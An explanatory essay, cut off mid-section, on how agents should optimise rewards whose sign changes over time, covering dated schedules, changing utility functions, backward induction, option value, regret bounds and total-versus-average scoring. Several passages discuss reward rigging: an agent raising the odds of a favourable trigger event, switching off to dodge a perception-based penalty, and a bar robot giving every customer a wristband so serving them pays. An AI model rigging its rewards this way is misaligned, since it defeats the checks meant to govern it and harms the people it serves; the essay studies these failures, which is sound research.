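# What to optimise when a reward function changes over time and is positive at some times and negative at others

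## The problem, and the terms needed to state it

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, usually gives the agent one fixed measure of how good each result is. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a program receives a number called the reward at each moment and learns to collect as much of it as it can. It is less clear what an agent should do when the same result is rewarded at some times and penalised at others, because "maximise the reward" can then mean several things, which can require different actions.

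Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips. Each day it receives a reward equal to the number of paperclips in existence, multiplied by +1 on Monday, -1 on Tuesday and +1 on Wednesday. Nothing after Wednesday counts. This example adapts an exchange in the comments on a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post was about finding a simple design for an agent that first maximises something and later minimises it.

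Suppose the agent makes all ten clips first thing on Monday and leaves them alone. Its daily rewards are 10, -10 and 10. Whether it can do better depends on whether it can also melt clips down and remake them. Even for this one outcome, people could reasonably disagree about how well the agent did, because its final reward was 10, its average was 3⅓ a day, and its reward on Tuesday was -10.

### Rewards, policies and horizons

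A reward, written $r_t$, is a number that rates what happens at one time step, here a day. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps that count, here three. Total reward is the sum of the rewards over the horizon, and average reward is that total divided by $T$. A snapshot reward is the reward at one chosen time step, such as the last day.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation and at each time. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines it as a mapping from histories to actions, where a history is the record of everything the agent has done, observed and received so far. "Make ten clips on Monday, then do nothing" and "make clips on any day but Tuesday" are both policies. A full policy also covers situations that may never come up, such as finding on Wednesday that somebody has stolen the clips.

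A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome or history, such that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility. The sum of the rewards is one possible utility function, but many utility functions are not originally defined as sums. *Utility versus Reward function* gives an example in which utility depends only on whether the agent ever takes a certain action, and the post's method of converting utilities into rewards fails on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that always works for finite histories, which is to make each step's reward the change in utility that the step causes. However, the reward may then depend on the entire past, in which case computing it requires a complete memory.

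The usual model for choices in sequence is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next, however the agent got there. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

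Here $E$ is the expected value, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the clip example, the state has to include the day as well as the number of clips, because ten clips earn opposite rewards on Monday and Tuesday.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the three rewards of 10, -10 and 10 are worth 10 - 9 + 8.1 = 9.1 as seen from Monday. With a factor of 1, which means no discounting, they are worth 10. Discounting can shrink Tuesday's loss but can't turn it into a gain, since every power of a positive number is positive, so the change of sign has to come from something else. Rationality doesn't require discounting either. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that the economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the standard form in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary and that its appeal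 was tractability. Lattimore and Hutter mention one case where discounting has a natural meaning, which is an agent that dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. The clip agent is sure to reach Wednesday, so we can use a factor of 1 for it.

### Averages over chances and averages over time

The expected value is an average over possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes the expected utility of an act $A$ as

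$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. No dates appear in this formula. It is easy to run it together with an average over days, especially when the thing under discussion is a reward that goes up and down.

Suppose the clip machine has an even chance of working on Monday, and that if it fails then, it never works. The rewards over the three days are either 10, -10, 10 or 0, 0, 0. Averaging over the two outcomes for each day gives expected rewards of 5, -5 and 5. Averaging over the three days instead gives 3⅓ if the machine works and 0 if it fails. Averaging over both outcomes and days gives 1⅔, which no single agent will get as its average reward.

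*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) sets the two operations side by side for a quantity $x$, with $N$ parallel cases and $T$ moments:

$$\langle x\rangle=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}x_i(t)\qquad\qquad \bar{x}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}x_i(t)$$

In an ergodic system, the two averages agree when $N$ and $T$ are large. The clip rewards are not ergodic, because Tuesday is the same day for every agent. A million agents with a million machines will average about -5 on Tuesday, and adding more agents does not change that. For the same reason, a known negative day is a different problem from a one-in-three chance of a negative sign every day. The average multiplier is +⅓ in both cases, but only an agent that knows the bad day is Tuesday can plan around it.

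One popular defence of expected value does appeal to time. If an agent repeats the same gamble many times, its average gain per trial will very probably be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many decisions come only once or a few times, and that the argument requires the trials to be independent, both in their probabilities and in what they contribute to utility. The defence doesn't apply to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, because they are parts of one history rather than repeated trials of the same gamble.

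The two averages can differ widely when gains and losses compound. For example, a gamble might multiply the stake by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The expected gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply the stake by 0.9, so a gambler who plays for a long time loses about 5% a round. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) discusses a gamble with the same long-run rate of loss, and calls its positive expected value misleading for the individual, who has no access to the results of many gamblers playing in parallel. The clip rewards add rather than compound, so this problem doesn't arise in that example, but substituting one average for the other would still be a mistake.

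### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Why maximise the expected value of anything, if not for the sake of the long run? The standard answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. It assumes four things about those preferences:

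- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, it still does after the same chance of some third lottery C enters both sides, and the reverse holds too.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.

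An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when $E[u(A)]\geq E[u(B)]$. This function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

The sizes of the utilities therefore matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is whether to take an umbrella on a day with a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

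The freedom to add a constant matters for any reward that is "positive at some times and negative at others", since that phrase can describe two quite different situations. Add 100 to every day's reward in the clip example and all the rewards become positive: 110, 90 and 110. Nothing about the choice has changed. Clips still hurt on Tuesday, and the same policies come out best. What makes the problem hard is that the *direction* flips, so that an extra clip raises the reward on one day and lowers it on the next. Multiplying by -1 is exactly what the theorem forbids, because it reverses every preference. (Adding a constant to each day is harmless only while every policy leads to the same number of days. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that summing utility over stages, an approach popular in AI, has strange consequences once a decision can affect how many stages there are.)

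The theorem does not involve time, and it works the same way whether the outcomes are bananas, cars or complete three-day histories of paperclips. An agent that wants clips on Monday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday can satisfy all four axioms, as can one that wants clips every day. The theorem also does not require the utility of a history to be a sum of daily amounts. To derive a sum, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about how preferences behave when one more step is added before a history. The axioms concern a single set of preferences, so whether an agent breaks them when its utility function changes depends on whether they apply to it at each moment or across its whole life.

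### A dated schedule and a change of utility function

In the LessWrong exchange, a commenter and the post's author were at first discussing different things. The commenter proposed a single formula that adds up paperclips over time and counts Tuesday's as negative. The author replied that the intended case was an agent whose values actually change, so that it first wants to maximise paperclips and then wants to minimise them.

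The commenter's formula is a dated reward schedule, meaning a single unchanging function that fixes in advance how each result counts at each date. For example, a shop owner who is taxed on the stock she holds on one particular day each year dislikes full shelves on that day. She knows this months ahead, and her preferences don't change when the day comes. If an agent's utility function changes, however, the agent judges the same history differently than before, including the parts that belong to other dates.

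Each row of the table below gives the weights an agent puts on a clip's existence on each of the three days. The last column gives the resulting value of ten clips that exist from Monday to Wednesday.

| Who is judging | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated schedule, agent on any day | +1 | -1 | +1 | 10 |
| Changing function, agent on Monday | +1 | +1 | +1 | 30 |
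| Changing function, agent on Tuesday | -1 | -1 | -1 | -30 |
| Changing function, agent on Wednesday | +1 | +1 | +1 | 30 |

Under the dated schedule, the agent considers Tuesday's clips bad whether it is asked on Monday or on Tuesday. Under the changing function, the agent on Monday wants there to be clips on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it regrets that there were any on Monday. In both cases, an agent asked each day only about that day's clips would answer "good, bad, good", so the daily signs are not enough to tell which problem the agent has.

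Lattimore and Hutter write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$, so each $k$ has its own row of weights. An agent is time-consistent if a plan it judges best now is one it will still judge best later, unless it gets new information. They prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later row, from its own date onwards, is a constant multiple of the first row.

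All their weights lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the constant positive. If weights can be negative, the condition must also require the constant to be positive. In the table, the changing agent's Tuesday row is -1 times its Monday row, so the best plan becomes the worst. The dated schedule meets the condition because its rows are identical. That half of the proof still holds with negative weights, since it uses only the linearity of the sum.

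A utility function can also change without any change of sign. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 once the 30 days are up. Their attitude to waiting stays the same, but the weights they give to the two dates change because they measure both from the current day. Similarly, an agent that always thinks "clips are good today and bad tomorrow" counts Tuesday's clips as bad on Monday and good on Tuesday, so it does not have a dated schedule.

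The distinction affects what an agent should do now. *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* describes accepting 50 units of disutility today in return for 1 unit of utility on every later day. With a fixed utility function, the person breaks even after fifty days. If that function counted some later days as negative according to their dates, only the arithmetic would change. But if the person's utility function itself changes tomorrow, so that the daily benefit now seems worthless or harmful, they have already borne the 50 units of disutility and there is no agreed way to count that loss.

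According to *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), a blog post on the philosopher's work, standard decision theory does not specify which utility function an agent should use when it knows that its utilities will change. Intuition favours the future function in some cases and the current one in others. The post argues that someone who loves water parks, but knows the love will be gone in twenty years, should not pay to join a twenty-year waiting list for one. It also argues that a liberal who expects to become illiberal should not choose an illiberal immigration policy to take effect after the change.

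So an agent that faces the signs +1, -1, +1 also needs to know what the reward measures. If the rule rewarded the making of clips rather than their existence, ten clips made on Tuesday and kept would earn a total of -10 instead of 0. The agent also needs to know whether to total the daily rewards, average them or count only Wednesday's. And if its utility function is going to change, it needs to know whether to judge outcomes by the function it holds on Monday, the one it will hold on Tuesday, or some mixture of them. An agent with a dated schedule doesn't face that last question, because it would give the same answer on every day of the week.

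## Planning for sign changes that are known or probable

An agent that knows on Monday how clips will count each day can use ordinary planning methods, because it still has one fixed objective, which is to maximise the sum of its rewards over all the days.

The clip agent's state already includes the day. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), a survey of learning in games with very many players, notes that putting the time in the state turns a problem with a finite horizon into one whose rules never change, but that it can be simpler to leave the states alone and give each function a time index. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, use the time index and treat a policy as a list of sub-policies, one for each step. They prove that with finitely many states and actions there is always a best policy that never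 randomises. They limit only the absolute size of the rewards, so the proof covers negative rewards.

The main tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With a time index and no discounting, it reads

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[r_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_{T+1}(s)=0$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the largest expected reward the agent can still collect from time $t$ onwards if it is in state $s$, and $p_t(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These values can be computed by backward induction. The last step is easy to solve because nothing counts after it, and each earlier step is then solved using the values from the step that follows it.

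### The clip example, solved from Wednesday

Suppose that at the start of each day the agent can make or melt any number of clips without penalty, as long as it never has more than ten. Let $n$ be the number it has before this adjustment and $n'$ the number it has after. The day's reward is $n'$ on Monday and Wednesday and $-n'$ on Tuesday.

On Wednesday the agent should have ten clips, so $V_3(n)=10$ whatever $n$ is. From Tuesday on it gets $-n'+V_3(n')=-n'+10$, which is highest when $n'=0$, so $V_2(n)=10$. From Monday on it gets $n'+10$, which is highest when $n'=10$, for a total of 20. The best plan is therefore to make ten clips on Monday, melt them on Tuesday and make ten again on Wednesday.

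| Plan | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total | Total if Tuesday counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten on Monday and keep them | 10 | -10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Make ten on Wednesday only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Make, melt and remake | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If melting and remaking a clip subtracts $c$ from the reward, the last plan yields $20-10c$, so it is worth following only when $c$ is below 1.

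Now suppose the agent can't destroy clips. On Tuesday it still has every clip it made on Monday, so $V_2(n)=10-n$, and Monday's total is $n'+10-n'=10$ for every $n'$. Each clip made on Monday earns one unit that day and loses one the next, so the agent is indifferent to how many it makes. If Tuesday's reward also counts double, then $V_2(n)=10-2n$ and Monday's total is $10-n'$. Waiting until Wednesday then yields 10, while making ten clips on Monday yields 0. An agent that looked only at the current day's reward would still make ten on Monday, because clips earn positive reward that day.

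A change of sign can also make no difference, if the agent can't affect the reward at the time. In the LessWrong post's example, the agent can neither make nor destroy clips for the first week. Tuesday's reward is then the same whatever the agent does, so it spends Tuesday building machinery for later. When the agent does have control, it may start preparing long before the sign changes. A commenter on the post imagined clips that count positively until Wednesday and negatively from Thursday on. The agent would make its clips out of something with a low melting point, build a furnace while clips still counted positively, and tip the clips into it at midnight on Wednesday.

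Under a dated schedule, the agent gains nothing by switching itself off on Tuesday, because the reward counts the clips that exist. Ten clips on a shelf give a reward of −10 that day whether or not the agent is running. If it switches off before melting them, its total falls from 20 to 10. If the reward instead measured what the agent perceives and were zero while it was off, switching off for Tuesday would earn 10 + 0 + 10 = 20, as much as melting the clips does.

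An agent that learns these values by trial and error also needs to know the date. Chen and Allen tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each state, in a grid world whose rules changed over time. The original version, which uses the same estimates at all times, failed to find the best route, but their versions that index the estimates by time found it.

The minus sign should go in Tuesday's reward, because putting it in the discount factor makes the agent's plans inconsistent over time. Chen and Allen allow discount factors to vary over time and even to exceed 1, but not to be negative. Suppose clips always earn +1 and the factor from each day to the next is -1. Seen from Monday, the three days have weights +1, -1 and (-1)(-1) = +1, exactly like the dated schedule. Seen from Tuesday, however, Tuesday's clips have weight +1 and Wednesday's have -1, so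 the agent abandons the plan it made on Monday. Monday's total is now $r_1-V_2$, which is highest when $V_2$, the total as valued on Tuesday, is as low as possible. Backward induction fails here because it assumes that maximising $V_2$ also helps to maximise Monday's total.

### "First this, then that" as a single goal

The post's author objected that although a date is easy to add to a reward function, he was working with a utility function. A commenter replied that a utility function can attach value to different things in different parts of a history. The difference between the two kinds of function doesn't matter when the number of steps is finite and known. We can then rewrite utilities as rewards, and *Utility versus Reward function* proves that we can also turn any reward function into a utility function that picks the same policies. In another LessWrong discussion, about an agent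 that makes cups until New Year and paperclips afterwards, a commenter compared the goal to a single, unchanging order for cups that are "grue", meaning green until a certain date and blue from then on.

This redescription is legitimate if the agent really does hold the combined goal on every date. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: the ranking of two dated payments depends on their sizes and the delay between them, and not on how far away they both are.
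- Time invariance: the agent ranks payments by their distance from the present, and does so in the same way on every day.
- Time consistency: the agent ranks the same two dated payments the same way on every day.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, but an agent can have time consistency alone. Suppose a clip exists for just one day. On Monday, the agent with the dated schedule would rather have it today than tomorrow, but also rather in two days than tomorrow, which breaks stationarity. On Tuesday, it would rather have the clip tomorrow than today, which breaks time invariance. But on both days it prefers a Wednesday clip to a Tuesday clip, so it is time-consistent. People can be like this too. In Halevy's main experiment, 117 students chose between a sum of money and a slightly different sum a week later, and chose again after four weeks. More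 than half were time-consistent, and about a quarter of those did not have stationary preferences.

Preferences can also seem to reverse because the description of an option leaves something out. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, considers someone who likes an occasional glass of wine. They want one today because they had none yesterday, but don't want one in ten days because they know they will have had one the day before. When day ten comes, they still don't want it. The person and their future self agree about every date, and "wine today" seems to go from good to bad only because it leaves out whether they have wine on the neighbouring days.

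In other cases the disagreement is real. The agent whose utility function changes, from the table in the previous section, also makes clips on Monday, melts them on Tuesday and remakes them on Wednesday, so watching it for three days would not distinguish it from the agent with the dated schedule. Suppose that on Monday somebody offers each agent a box that protects clips from melting until Wednesday. The agent with the dated schedule refuses, since the box would cut its total from 20 to 10. The changing agent, judging on Monday that clips are good on all three days, expects 30 with the box and 20 without it, and would give up as much as 10 to get it. Describing the changing agent as wanting "clips, then no clips, then clips" wrongly implies that on Monday it dislikes Tuesday clips. The description resolves the conflict between its Monday and Tuesday functions by applying each only to its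 own day, which may be reasonable but needs an argument.

The way a goal refers to time can hide the same problem. Lattimore and Hutter compare an agent that cares about rewards up to a fixed date with one that always cares about only the current step and the next. The first agent is time-consistent. In their example, the second agent can take a reward or move on to a slightly larger one. At each step it plans to collect at the next, so it never collects anything.

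We could describe even these agents as having one complicated goal, but we can't use a goal that can always be found afterwards to work out what the agent should do. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts AI researcher Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour, even a creature's constant twitching, maximises some utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows how to construct such a function, by rewarding whatever the agent does at each step enough to outweigh all later rewards. The post then shows that this is no longer possible for every behaviour if only the final state can have value. For example, if an agent can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is, its behaviour is optimal only if all states are equally good, since otherwise it should leave a worse state for a better one. The dated clip schedule constrains what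 the agent should do for a similar reason, since it fixes in advance that only the number of clips and the date matter.

### Waiting to learn the sign

Suppose now that only Wednesday counts, and that the agent doesn't know which way. With probability 0.7 each clip will be worth +1, and with probability 0.3 it will be worth -1. The agent can make ten clips, and once made they are permanent. Making them now has an expected value of

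$$0.7\times 10+0.3\times(-10)=4$$

If the agent can wait until it learns the sign, it makes the clips only if the sign is positive, which has an expected value of $0.7\times10+0.3\times0=7$. This is 3 more than if it doesn't wait, because waiting avoids an expected loss of 3. The agent is still maximising ordinary expected utility, but the state now has to include what it knows about the sign.

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s for decisions that are hard to undo, such as those about dams and forests. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information that an agent gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In the clip example, the 3 units gained by waiting disappear if any one of these is missing. For instance, if the agent could melt the clips for free, it could make them now,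 melt them if the sign turned out negative, and expect 7 units without waiting.

A forecast is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the agent can wait for a prediction that is right 80% of the time, whichever sign is coming. It would make clips after a "positive" forecast and not after a "negative" one, for an expected value of $10\times(0.7\times0.8-0.3\times0.2)=5$, so waiting gains only 1. If the forecast is right 70% of the time or less, the agent does at least as well by making the clips whatever the forecast, so waiting gains nothing.

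Waiting can also mean giving up some reward. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares quasi-option value with the "option value" that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck identified in business investment. Both arise when an investment is irreversible and waiting resolves uncertainty about its returns. According to Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the agent waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of waiting. Suppose that making the clips at once also earns a certain bonus of 2. Acting now is then worth 6, waiting with the prospect of learning is worth 7, and waiting without learning is worth 4. Learning is still worth 3, but the agent gains only 1 by waiting. If the bonus were more than 3, the agent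 should make the clips now and accept the risk.

### A fixed utility function that turns a maximiser into a minimiser

The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the post behind the clip example, used uncertainty to produce a reversal on purpose. Let $u$ be an ordinary utility function, such as the number of clips at the end. Let $X$ be a random variable that is 1 with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The agent can't influence $X$ and learns its value at some time $t$; Armstrong suggested tying it to a cosmic event. The agent maximises

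$$u^{\#}=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}Xu-u$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is $200Xu-u$, which equals $199u$ if $X=1$ and $-u$ if $X=0$. Before time $t$, a clip that will exist whatever the value of $X$ has an expected value of $0.01\times199-0.99\times1=1$, so the agent wants more clips. At time $t$, there is a 99% chance that it learns $X=0$, in which case each clip is worth $-1$ and it wants fewer. There is a 1% chance that it learns $X=1$ and continues to want more.

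The agent's information changes but its utility function doesn't, so it can meet all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and its earlier and later selves agree about what to do in each case. But the agent knows before time $t$ that it will probably want to get rid of its clips, and it will make fewer of them to keep that possible. Suppose it can make either ten permanent clips or a smaller number $k$ that it can melt later, with no chance to make more after time $t$. The permanent clips are worth 10. The meltable clips are worth $0.01\times199k=1.99k$, since the agent melts them if $X=0$ and keeps them if $X=1$. Six meltable clips are worth 11.94, so the agent prefers them to ten permanent ones.

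Armstrong therefore suggested multiplying the first term by a large number $\Omega$, to give $\Omega\frac{2}{\varepsilon}Xu-u$. With $\Omega=100$, ten permanent clips are worth 1,990 and $k$ meltable ones are worth $199.99k$, so the agent won't give up even one clip in ten for flexibility. But the reversal then needs stronger evidence. In the original version, the agent becomes a minimiser once its probability that $X=1$ drops below 1 in 200, half its starting value. With $\Omega=100$, the probability has to fall below 1 in 20,000, so an ambiguous signal may leave the agent maximising. The agent with $u^{\#}$ plans for its reversal. In the comments, Armstrong said that he would ideally like an agent that is indifferent to being reversed, but that a standard utility function probably can't provide one.

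The construction also depends on the agent being unable to influence $X$. If it has ten clips that it can melt, each percentage point it adds to the probability that $X=1$ is worth $0.01\times199\times10=19.9$, as much as its entire expected reward at the start. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat the general case in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Their "compound reward" consists of several reward functions, each multiplied by an indicator of whether a certain event occurred. They require the events to be "unriggable", meaning that the agent's policy does not affect their probability.

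Their example of what happens otherwise is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where serving a drink earns +1 if the customer has a wristband and -1 if not. Humans check one visitor in a hundred and penalise the robot for mistakes. If the robot is scored only on its work at the door, it gives wristbands to those who look old enough, and if it is scored only on its work at the bar, it serves those who have them. If it maximises the two rewards together, it gives everybody a wristband, because this makes the reward for serving them positive, although the sign of that reward was supposed to depend on the customer.

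### Changes that the agent cannot see coming

In all these cases the agent knows when the sign will change, or at least how likely a change is. If it knows neither, it has to learn from the rewards it gets, and what it learns may later become wrong. The standard model is a non-stationary Markov decision process, in which the rewards, the transition probabilities or both can change over time. Usually the agent goes through $M$ episodes of $T$ steps each, and the changes happen between episodes.

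Researchers measure performance here by regret, which is the shortfall in total reward against some comparison policy. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the choice of comparison the "comparator problem". Dynamic regret uses the best policy for each episode:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(V_m^{*}-V_m^{\pi}\right)$$

where $V_m^{*}$ is the best possible expected reward in episode $m$ and $V_m^{\pi}$ is what the agent's policy earns. Static regret instead compares the agent with the single policy that would have done best had it been used in every episode.

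Suppose each day is an episode. Every morning the agent makes ten clips or none, in the evening it learns whether clips were worth +1 or -1 each that day, and overnight the clips vanish. If the values over three days are +1, -1 and +1, an agent that always makes clips earns 10 in total. No fixed choice does better, so its static regret is 0. Making clips only on the first and third days would have earned 20, so its dynamic regret is 10.

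Static regret is easier to keep low. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that when only the rewards change, known algorithms keep it to about $\sqrt{SAM}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, even if an adversary picks the rewards. With fixed transition probabilities, the comparison depends only on the average reward function over all episodes. The paper also proves that static regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{M}$ even if the adversary picks the transition probabilities too. However, the bound becomes $\sqrt{(SA)^T M}$, which is exponential in episode length, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

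However, low static regret may be worth very little when rewards change sign. If the sign alternates daily for a year, the rewards from any fixed choice add up to about zero, so an agent can match the best fixed choice and still earn about nothing. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) calls static regret inappropriate when the best policy may change over time, and dynamic regret seems the better measure for this problem.

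However, no algorithm can keep dynamic regret low without some limit on change. Suppose a fair coin decides each day's sign after the agent has acted. Making clips and not making them both have an expected reward of 0, while the best choice in hindsight earns 10 on half the days. Whatever the agent does, its dynamic regret averages 5 a day. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) derives the same result in online optimisation, a related field, where dynamic regret grows in proportion to time unless something restricts how the objective changes.

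One possible restriction is on the number of changes. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, consider rewards and transition probabilities that stay constant for a stretch and then change abruptly, $N$ times in all. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's dynamic regret is at most

$$\sqrt{S\,A\,T^3\,N\,M}$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. DARLING runs an ordinary learning algorithm, but now and then it inserts an episode of random actions to check whether average rewards or transition probabilities have shifted. If they have, it discards what it has learned and starts again. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but we can shift and rescale the clip rewards to fit, since every episode has the same length. A change of sign is then a change like any other.

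Dividing the bound by $M$ gives a limit on the average shortfall per episode that scales with $\sqrt{N/M}$. If changes become a hundred times rarer, this limit improves only tenfold. If the sign flips in every episode, $N$ is about as large as $M$, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes, which makes it too weak to be useful. The proof also assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to detect each one, and that random actions reach every state often enough. In experiments that mostly violated these conditions, with 50,000 episodes and an average of up to 659 changes, DARLING still collected more reward than every rival method on ten benchmarks. Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof behind MASTER, the previous leading method for agents that don't know how often things change, and they believe the error can't be fixed.

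Other work limits the total amount of change, called a "variation budget", instead of the number of changes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this budget for both rewards and transitions. For changing transition probabilities, *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) obtains dynamic regret of about $M^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, where $V$ is the total variation, and notes that this agrees with earlier results for decision processes. This approach allows many small changes, but it doesn't help when a reward flips completely every day, because $V$ then grows as fast as $M$ and the bound is again proportional to $M$.

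Such an agent may still do well if the flips follow a pattern. If the signs alternate daily, it can treat every two days as one episode and include the day in the state. The reward function is then the same in every episode, and the problem is like one with a dated schedule, except that the agent has to learn which day has the negative sign.

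## Snapshot, total or average: what the numbers add up to

All the planning methods above are designed to maximise the sum of daily rewards. This assumes that rewards from different days should be added together, and whether they should depends partly on what one day's reward measures.

### What one day's reward measures

The clip agent's reward depends on a stock, an amount that exists at a given time. It could instead depend on a flow, an amount produced over a period, such as the number of clips the agent makes that day. Suppose it is Tuesday morning and ten clips are left over from Monday. If the reward depends on the stock, each existing clip lowers it by one unit, so the agent should melt them. If the reward depends on the flow, the agent only has to leave its machine off. The old clips don't affect Tuesday's reward, so the agent can wait to melt them until Wednesday, when it needs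 room for ten new ones.

A flow can also be net, so that the agent's score for the day is the number of clips it makes minus the number it melts. Melting ten clips on Tuesday then counts as making -10, and Tuesday's minus sign turns this into a reward of +10. Let $n_t$ be the number of clips at the end of day $t$, starting from none. If every day had a plus sign, the total net flow would be

$$n_1+(n_2-n_1)+(n_3-n_2)=n_3$$

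which is simply Wednesday's stock, so the total of the flow is a snapshot of the stock. With Tuesday's sign reversed, the earlier terms no longer cancel:

$$n_1-(n_2-n_1)+(n_3-n_2)=2n_1-2n_2+n_3$$

Making, melting and remaking ten clips now earns 30 instead of 20, and the total depends on what the agent had along the way as well as what it has at the end.

The time of day at which the clips are counted also matters. If the agent melts its ten clips at noon on Tuesday, a count in the morning gives -10 and a count in the evening gives 0. The measure could instead cover the whole day, as the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons proposed for feelings. *Conceptual Differences Between Decision Utility And Experienced Utility* (Ormanidhi, 2020) describes his diagrams. Jevons drew a rectangle for each minute, with its height showing the intensity of the feeling, then replaced the rectangles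 with a smooth curve. The area under the curve is the quantity of feeling. Measured this way, ten clips that exist for half of Tuesday earn -5.

People often judge a lasting state by the moment it begins. In *Back to Bentham?*, a paper on measuring pleasure and pain over time, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) note that buyers seem to consider how it will feel to get a thing and neglect what it will be like to have it. They suggest that most people misjudge how happy paraplegics are because they imagine becoming paraplegic and judge all the years that follow by that event.

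### Three scores for the same plan

From here on, the reward is again the day's stock of clips. Suppose the agent can also end the whole process on Monday night, so there is no Tuesday or Wednesday to score. This differs from switching itself off, as in the previous section, where the clips on the shelf were still counted.

| Plan | Daily rewards | Total | Average | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
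| Make ten on Monday and keep them | 10, -10, 10 | 10 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Make, melt and remake | 10, 0, 10 | 20 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Make ten on Monday and end the process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The total is highest for making, melting and remaking, and the average is highest for stopping. The snapshot of the last day is the same for all three plans. Unlike the other two scores, it doesn't depend on whether there were ten clips or none on Tuesday. That is fine if only the final result matters, as it might for a harvest or an exam. But if the agent can end the process, the last day falls on different days for different plans, and a plan may have no snapshot for a fixed date, as the stopped process has none for Tuesday.

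Total and average always agree if every plan lasts the same known number of steps. Let $R_\pi$ be the total reward from policy $\pi$. For a fixed $T$,

$$E\left[\frac{R_\pi}{T}\right]=\frac{E[R_\pi]}{T}$$

so the average is the total divided by the same positive number for every policy, and dividing by a positive number never changes an order. Of the two plans above that last three days, making, melting and remaking wins on both scores. It makes no difference that some of the rewards are negative. An agent that is certain to reach Wednesday can therefore ignore the choice between total and average, and the disagreement begins only when the length can vary.

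When the number of days varies, the total counts a missing day as a reward of 0, while the average counts it as equal to the average of the days that did happen. For example, if we fill in the stopped process's missing Tuesday and Wednesday with 10 each, its average is still 10.

### Where zero lies

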